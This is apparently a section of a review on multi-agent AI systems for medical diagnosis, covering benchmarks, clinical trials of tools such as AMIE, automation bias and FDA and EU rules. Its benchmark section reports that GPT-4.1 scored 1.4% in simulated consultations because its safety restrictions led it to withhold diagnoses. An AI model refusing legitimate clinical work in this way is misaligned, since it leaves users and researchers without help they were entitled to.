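*AI Consilium*, published in October 2026, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight models wrote second opinions on 190 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model played every role on its own panel. For each case, it chose up to five clinical roles, wrote a separate opinion in each, and merged the opinions into a report, which the roles then reviewed and voted on for up to five rounds.

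A judge model scored the leading role's opinion and the panel's final report from 0 to 3 on several criteria. These are the scores for the version with a fixed format:

| Criterion | Eight models, one role | Eight models, panel | GPT-5.6 Sol, one role | GPT-5.6 Sol, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 2.02 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.85 |
| Choice of priorities | 2.31 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 2.95 |
| Coherent reasoning | 2.46 | 2.82 | 2.81 | 2.97 |
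| Safety | 2.02 | 2.13 | 2.48 | 2.94 |
| Final conclusion | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.88 | 1.69 |

The panel's reports were better organised and more accurate about the facts of the case. The score for the final conclusion, which includes whether the diagnosis is right, rose only slightly on average and fell for GPT-5.6 Sol. That fall is weak evidence against the panel, because the judge was least reliable on this criterion, where its scores differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.67 points on a three-point range.

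The differential score had almost no room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's leading role, judged on its full reasoning, scored a perfect 3.00 for the differential in every case, and the panel scored 2.95. A stricter scale might have shown a difference between them, since Rao and colleagues found that similar models were weakest at differentials.

The comparison in the table is also uneven. The judge received the panel's full report, but received the leading role's opinion without the reasoning that came before it. A full report has more room for relevant facts and safety warnings.

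Unequal compute is an even larger problem. The panels used an average of 133,300 tokens per case, and *AI Consilium* did not test one model working alone with the same number of tokens. The paper acknowledges that it therefore can't separate the benefit of discussion from that of extra sampling and review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to check and rewrite its own opinion several times would have been a simple control.

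Reports that took more rounds of discussion didn't score higher. Those accepted after one round averaged 2.53, compared with 2.42 after two rounds and 2.44 after three or more. The cases were about equally complex, but the models differed in how readily they agreed, so these figures don't show that stopping earlier would help. The models also chose the maximum of five roles in 82.9% of cases, which suggests that they weren't choosing roles to suit each patient.

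### Agents that can search and run code

*AI Consilium* supports its warning about compute with a larger benchmark. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 4 alone with OpenManus, an agent system built on the same model. OpenManus can browse the web, run code and edit files, but it isn't a panel of medical specialists.

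| Test | Llama 4 alone | Best OpenManus version | Tokens, alone | Tokens, OpenManus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations (214 MedQA cases) | 51.4% | 60.3% | 14,576 | 168,957 |
| MedAgentsBench (862 hard questions) | 23.2% | 30.3% | 276 | 29,150 |

The gain in the consultations was 19 cases out of 214, which was not statistically significant, so OpenManus must have misdiagnosed a fair number of cases that Llama 4 got right. The unmodified OpenManus scored only 48.1%, below Llama 4 alone. The later versions added medical instructions and worked examples, which the single model didn't receive, so the better prompt could account for part of the gain.

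The gain on the hard questions was clearly significant, but OpenManus used about 100 times as many tokens. GPT-4.1 answering directly got 28.8% right with 274 tokens, and the difference between it and OpenManus could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4.1's results also show how misleading a failed baseline can be. It scored 1.4% in the simulated consultations, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its safety restrictions. On a related set of cases with images, it gave no diagnosis in over 90%. Comparing OpenManus only with GPT-4.1 would have shown a 59-point gain in the consultations, nearly all of it due to GPT-4.1's failure to answer.

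In MedAgentBoard, agents had their clearest success in data analysis rather than diagnosis. One task was to build models that predict outcomes from hospital records. The multi-agent system OpenManus succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts and produced nothing in 1, while the single model succeeded in 1 and produced nothing in 6. But the agents could run their code and see the errors, whereas the single model only wrote code. Giving the single model the same tools would show whether using multiple agents added anything.

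### Dividing long instructions among small models

Small models may benefit from a panel because each agent has less to process. *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (Wu, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 90 patients whose headaches were caused by another condition, such as an infection or a bleed. The task was to identify which of seven warning signs each patient had, such as a stiff neck or a headache that peaks within an hour.

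An orchestrator read each case and sent it to specialist agents, each responsible for one sign. A single model looked for all seven signs at once. The prompts were either short questions or detailed criteria from clinical guidelines, and the results are F1 scores:

| Model | Single, short | Single, guidelines | Panel, short | Panel, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
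| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

With short questions, the panel did worse than the single model in four of the five cases. The guidelines worsened the results of each single model and improved those of each panel. The most likely explanation is that a small model has difficulty applying seven sets of criteria in one prompt but can apply them one at a time.

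The paper's abstract states that the panel with guidelines consistently scored highest, but with Llama the single model did slightly better using the short prompt. The experiment also doesn't show that an orchestrator is necessary, because an ordinary program could ask a single model about the seven signs one at a time. The system already needed such a program to call specialists the orchestrator had failed to call.

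Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a stronger baseline in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*. They studied treatment rather than diagnosis, in patients whose conditions or drugs conflicted. In the baseline, a general-practitioner agent worked through the patient's goals, medicines and conflicts before writing a plan. In the team version, the agent did the same but could then call in specialists to resolve the conflicts. The difference between the two versions therefore comes from the specialists, although their calls also add compute.

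The researchers concluded that the single agent did as well as the team, but with only four cases and four models, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In the case that looked hardest, a man with a recent heart stent needed urgent lung surgery, so both stopping and continuing his blood-thinning drugs were dangerous. For this case, the team's plan was more complete than the single agent's with three of the four models. Mistral Small, the smallest model, improved most, from three of the six recommended actions to five and a half (an imprecise match counted as half).

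### Why the findings clash

The survey *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes the gains from multiple agents as "uneven and sometimes illusory" once studies account for cost and consistency. Differences in the baseline explain much of this. Panels tend to beat a single model given a short prompt, but much of their lead disappears when that model reasons step by step or answers several times. The Multi-Agent Conversation framework's lead over GPT-4 shrank in the same way. Panels are also slow, according to ConfAgents' timings.

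The strength of the backbone matters too. Small models make more errors for a panel to correct and have more trouble with long instructions. But a weak backbone doesn't guarantee a gain, as the headache panels with short questions show, and o3-mini gained more from MDAgents than its strength alone would predict. Question difficulty probably matters as much as the model, because no panel can improve much on a score already near the maximum.

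*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared a single model from OpenAI's o1 series with physicians on written cases and on emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model generally did better. So when a panel beats doctors, its design may have contributed nothing.

The kind of task could also matter. In *AgentClinic*, turning MedQA questions into simulated consultations lowered some models' accuracy to less than a tenth of its original level. A system that must ask for findings can go wrong in more ways, so it may gain more from a separate agent that tracks missing information. In MedAgentBoard, panels also did better on multiple-choice questions about radiology images, where MedAgents scored 77.1% and the best single-model method scored 69.6%. But an image-reading model trained for the task scored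 higher still, at 89.1%.

These explanations are plausible but largely untested, because the studies changed the task, the backbone model and the baseline together. Running the five versions of the fair test with one small model and one current frontier model, on both vignettes and sequential cases, would distinguish between them. With a few hundred cases, this would cost far less than a clinical trial of a panel that might prove unnecessary.

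## Testing the system with doctors and patients

Testing a system in a clinic is harder and riskier than testing it on benchmark cases, where every case has a recorded diagnosis and errors harm nobody. Some patients' symptoms go away before anyone explains them, and a wrong answer can delay treatment. The safest approach is to test the system in stages, giving it more influence over care only after it has done well with less.

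### Four stages of testing

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded grading | Experts grade answers from the system and from doctors without knowing which is which | Whether the reasoning is sound | Whether the system copes with live patients and records |
| Silent running | The system works on live records, but nobody treating the patient sees its output | Accuracy and speed on ordinary patients | How doctors would react to the advice |
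| Supervised use | Doctors or patients see the output, and a clinician is ready to step in | Practical problems and obvious dangers | Whether it is safe without the supervisor |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides which patients, doctors or clinics get the system | Whether patients do better | Which part of the system helped |

The *Science* study of OpenAI's o1 series, a single model, is an example of the first stage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the researchers graded diagnoses of past emergency patients at three points between triage and hospital admission. Grading at several points shows whether a system is useful early, when the doctor knows least.

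Silent running exposes the system to the gaps and delays of live records. But if the system suggests a disease that no doctor tested for, there may be no result to check the suggestion against, so researchers have to follow the patients for weeks afterwards. A silent system also can't order tests, so this stage is a poor way to evaluate sequential diagnosis.

A randomized trial needs many patients because serious diagnostic errors are fairly rare. Suppose 2% of patients come to serious harm from a wrong or late diagnosis, and the system would halve that rate. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a single model lowered the rate to 1% and a panel lowered it to 0.8%, detecting the difference between them would take about 35,000 patients in each group. Patient trials are therefore unlikely to settle whether a panel beats a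 single model, so builders should answer that question earlier, with cheaper tests.

### Which errors to count

Top-k accuracy treats all mistakes alike, so a clinical study also has to count the ones that matter to patients.

Missing a dangerous disease is usually the worst error, but counting only missed cases would favour a system that raises the alarm for everyone. If 20 of 1,000 patients with chest pain had a pulmonary embolism, a system that detects 95% of embolisms and correctly clears 90% of the other patients would find 19 and miss one. It would also raise 98 false alarms, so only about one in six of its warnings would be right. A benchmark that includes only patients with the disease can't measure these false alarms.

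Needless tests are harder to define, because a normal result can be what the doctor needed. Reviewers should judge each test order by what was known at the time, without seeing the result. Studies should measure delay from the patient's arrival to the right treatment, not just to the system's answer. MDAgents took about four minutes on a high-complexity case, which matters little if it avoids a day's wait for the wrong scan but could matter a great deal in a stroke.

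### AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess

Google's AMIE has reached the third stage. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AMIE at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. *The Lancet* published a version of the study in October 2026.

AMIE is a single agent, but it does much of what separate agents do in other systems. It runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 and keeps a patient summary, a working differential, a list of missing information and a draft plan. Its instructions change as the conversation moves through five phases: introductions, questions, checking the leading diagnoses, presenting them and wrapping up.

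The study worked like this:

1. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, the patient typed answers to AMIE's questions at home.
2. A doctor watched the whole conversation by video call and could stop it. The reasons for stopping were a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, potential clinical harm, or the patient's own request.
3. AMIE gave the patient possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment, and the supervising doctor then corrected any errors.
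4. A different clinician received the transcript and saw the patient as usual.
5. Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output used the patient's chart to decide on the final diagnosis.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 of those attended the appointment. No supervisor had to stop a conversation, which is reassuring, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded people who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or did not have a computer.

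Supervisors did step in to make smaller corrections. The preprint reports three, including one where AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The published version seems to use a broader count. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one hallucination and five conversations in which clinical information was added. A doctor also rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the false alarm made the patient anxious, a harm that simulated patients can't experience.

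AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients, in its top three for 73 and in its top seven for 88. These counts include answers that were very close but not exact.

The reference diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and the clinicians who made many of those diagnoses could have read AMIE's list first. AMIE tended to score higher on these patients than on the 46 whose diagnosis a test confirmed. The unconfirmed cases may have been easier, since many urgent care complaints clear up without further tests, but some clinicians could also have adopted AMIE's suggestion.

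The same problem affects the comparison with the clinicians. Eight doctors graded both sides' differentials and treatment plans, with three grading each case. To hide the source, the researchers cut the two differentials to the same length and put the plans into a common format. The graders guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the differentials or in the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the patient, and many had also read AMIE's transcript. A fair comparison would have needed some clinicians who never received the transcript.

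Clinicians who had read the transcript returned 44 surveys. In 33 of them, they found it helpful, and in 57%, they thought it may have changed what they did. In another 16 surveys, the clinician hadn't had a chance to read it. The surveys can't show whether any changes were for the better.

Schaekermann (2026) announced the results for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Clinicians said in interviews that they built rapport faster with patients who had used AMIE. But the study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). According to Hits Radio, the published study concludes that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

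Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces the next step, a better-designed trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared care with and without a language model across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A single OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Of these clinicians' patients, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better afterwards, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

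### Microsoft's planned emergency study

MAI-DxO's results so far come from simulations, but it is due to be tested at the same hospital. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Microsoft hasn't given a start date. 字母榜 reports that the study will take place in the emergency department and test whether MAI-DxO can help with triage (deciding who needs treatment first).

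If the doctors don't see MAI-DxO's output, this test will be close to silent running, except that the system will question the patients. The test could show whether MAI-DxO recognises urgent cases, but not whether patients do better when doctors use it.

Triage also differs from the task in Microsoft's benchmark. It mostly happens before any tests, so much of MAI-DxO's advantage in choosing cheaper tests may not apply. A triage nurse needs to know whether a patient can wait, not which rare disease the patient has. The study should therefore count the urgent patients the system ranks too low and the stable patients it ranks too high.

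The researchers could also use this study to test the five roles, by randomly assigning some patients to the same model without them.

The choice of hospital limits how far the results would apply elsewhere. Beth Israel Deaconess supplied the MIMIC-IV records, including the emergency cases in Microsoft's *Science* paper, and hosted both the AMIE and o1 studies. A system that suits this hospital's patients and record-keeping could still do worse at a small rural hospital.

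### Tairex and Doctronic

Some multi-agent systems are already in use. Tairex, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, launched one in Beijing on 21 October 2026. *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体* (马, 2026) describes 54 AI doctors covering more than 20 departments. For a complicated case, agents from several specialties can form a team and advise the human doctor, who makes the final decision. The agents train on millions of synthetic patients, which the company generates from guidelines and medical literature.

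By July 2026, outpatient clinics in 18 departments of Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital were testing the system, and more than 40 doctors used it regularly. The company reports that these doctors became 30% more efficient, measured by the length of outpatient visits. It also reports that its agents score over 96% on MedQA.

Neither figure shows that the diagnoses improved. Visits could be shorter because the system takes the history or writes the notes, neither of which needs the panel, or because doctors check less. Forty doctors across 18 departments is only two or three in each, and they may well be the most enthusiastic ones. A more convincing test would randomly assign clinic days to run with or without the system, then count how many patients returned within a few weeks and received a different diagnosis.

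Doctronic, a US telehealth service, also describes its system as multi-agent. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025) compared that system with clinicians on 500 consecutive urgent care video visits. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed preferred the system's in 36.1% and the clinician's in 9.3%, and judged the rest equivalent.

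The study used real patients, an advantage over most research on panels. But Doctronic and a clinician can both miss the same disease and still agree, and only follow-up would reveal the error. They agreed more often on treatment (99.2%) than on diagnosis (81%), which suggests that many of the illnesses were mild enough for the exact diagnosis to make little difference to treatment. The study also didn't compare Doctronic with a single model, so it can't show whether the system needs its many agents.

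### How doctors respond to advice

An accurate system helps patients only if doctors know when to follow its advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual reference sources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently ignored a lot of good advice or didn't know how to ask for it.

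Doctors can also follow bad advice from AI, a problem known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. One group received correct advice on all six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, but the group given the errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other group.

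Explaining a model's advice to clinicians may do little to protect them from its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on cases of acute breathing failure. Their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with advice from a reasonably accurate model and fell by 11.3 points with advice from a deliberately biased one. When clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the smaller drop could have been due to chance.

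All three trials presented the advice as coming from one system. A panel of agents could make automation bias worse, because several agents that agree look like several independent opinions. Suppose a doctor thinks a diagnosis has a 50% chance of being correct, and each agent supports the diagnosis 70% of the time when it is correct and 30% of the time when it is wrong. One agent's support should raise the doctor's estimate to 70%, and support from five independent agents should raise it to almost 99%. But if the five agents are the same model and always agree, their support should raise it only to 70%.

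Real panels fall between these extremes, often nearer the second. The panels that Nguyen Van and colleagues tested usually agreed after discussion even when they were wrong, so a doctor who treated a unanimous diagnosis as almost certain would be badly misled.

An experiment could measure this directly by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis in three forms: as one model's opinion, as the unanimous view of five named specialists, and as the unanimous view of five agents labelled as copies of one model. If the special
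 version misled more doctors than the single opinion, the presentation would be the cause. If the version labelled as copies misled fewer doctors than the specialist version, honest labels would be a simple remedy.

A more practical safeguard is to record the doctor's own diagnosis before showing the panel's. This keeps at least one opinion independent and lets evaluators see whether the advice corrected a mistake or caused one. Brodeur and colleagues report that the doctors who supervised AMIE also warned about anchoring on its output. In that study, the clinicians received AMIE's list before they saw the patient.

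### What US and EU regulators ask

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

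A panel that reads a radiologist's written report could meet the first condition, but a panel with an agent that reads the X-ray itself would not. A service that gives diagnoses directly to patients fails the third condition.

The fourth condition is the most interesting for a panel. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on, and what patient information is missing or unusual. The FDA also considers a professional making an urgent decision unlikely to have time for a proper review. An emergency triage product like the one Microsoft plans to study would therefore probably need FDA authorization as a device.

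A long transcript of agents talking doesn't necessarily let a doctor review the basis for a diagnosis. It may take longer to read than the patient's notes, and an agent's stated reasons may not be why the model gave its answer. "Five of five specialists agree" gives the doctor nothing to check. A short list of the findings for and against each disease, with the exact guideline passages, would be much more useful. Somebody still has to confirm that the passages support the claims, since DeepRare's references could be accurate without supporting its claims.

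The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, which an outside body must assess. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

Devices that need an outside assessment also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which separately lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally set to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November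 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

Regulators also care about changes after approval, which is awkward for systems designed to run on any backbone model. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the results combine data from patients who talked to one model with data from patients who talked to the other. The FDA lets a developer get certain future changes approved in advance, along with the tests that each must pass. Changing a panel's backbone changes every agent that runs on it, so the developer would need to test the whole system again.

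### What record to keep

A builder needs the log of votes and findings to trace errors within the panel. Using the system on patients calls for a wider record, which connects the panel's output to what the doctor did and what happened next:

- the version of each model, its instructions and the document collection in use that day
- the information the system had at each point, with the time it arrived
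- the passages that the agents retrieved, with their dates
- what the doctor or patient saw on the screen, and when
- the doctor's diagnosis before and after reading the advice, and any tests ordered because of it
- the final diagnosis after follow-up, and whether a test, a specialist or the first doctor's judgement established it

The last three are easy to leave out because they come from the hospital's systems, not the panel's. Without them, nobody can tell whether the panel suggested a needless scan, or whether it identified a dangerous disease that the doctor then dismissed. Six months of storage may also be too short, since a missed cancer can take longer than that to be discovered.

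A hospital can't recreate this record later by running the case again, because the model may give a different answer or its developer may have withdrawn it.
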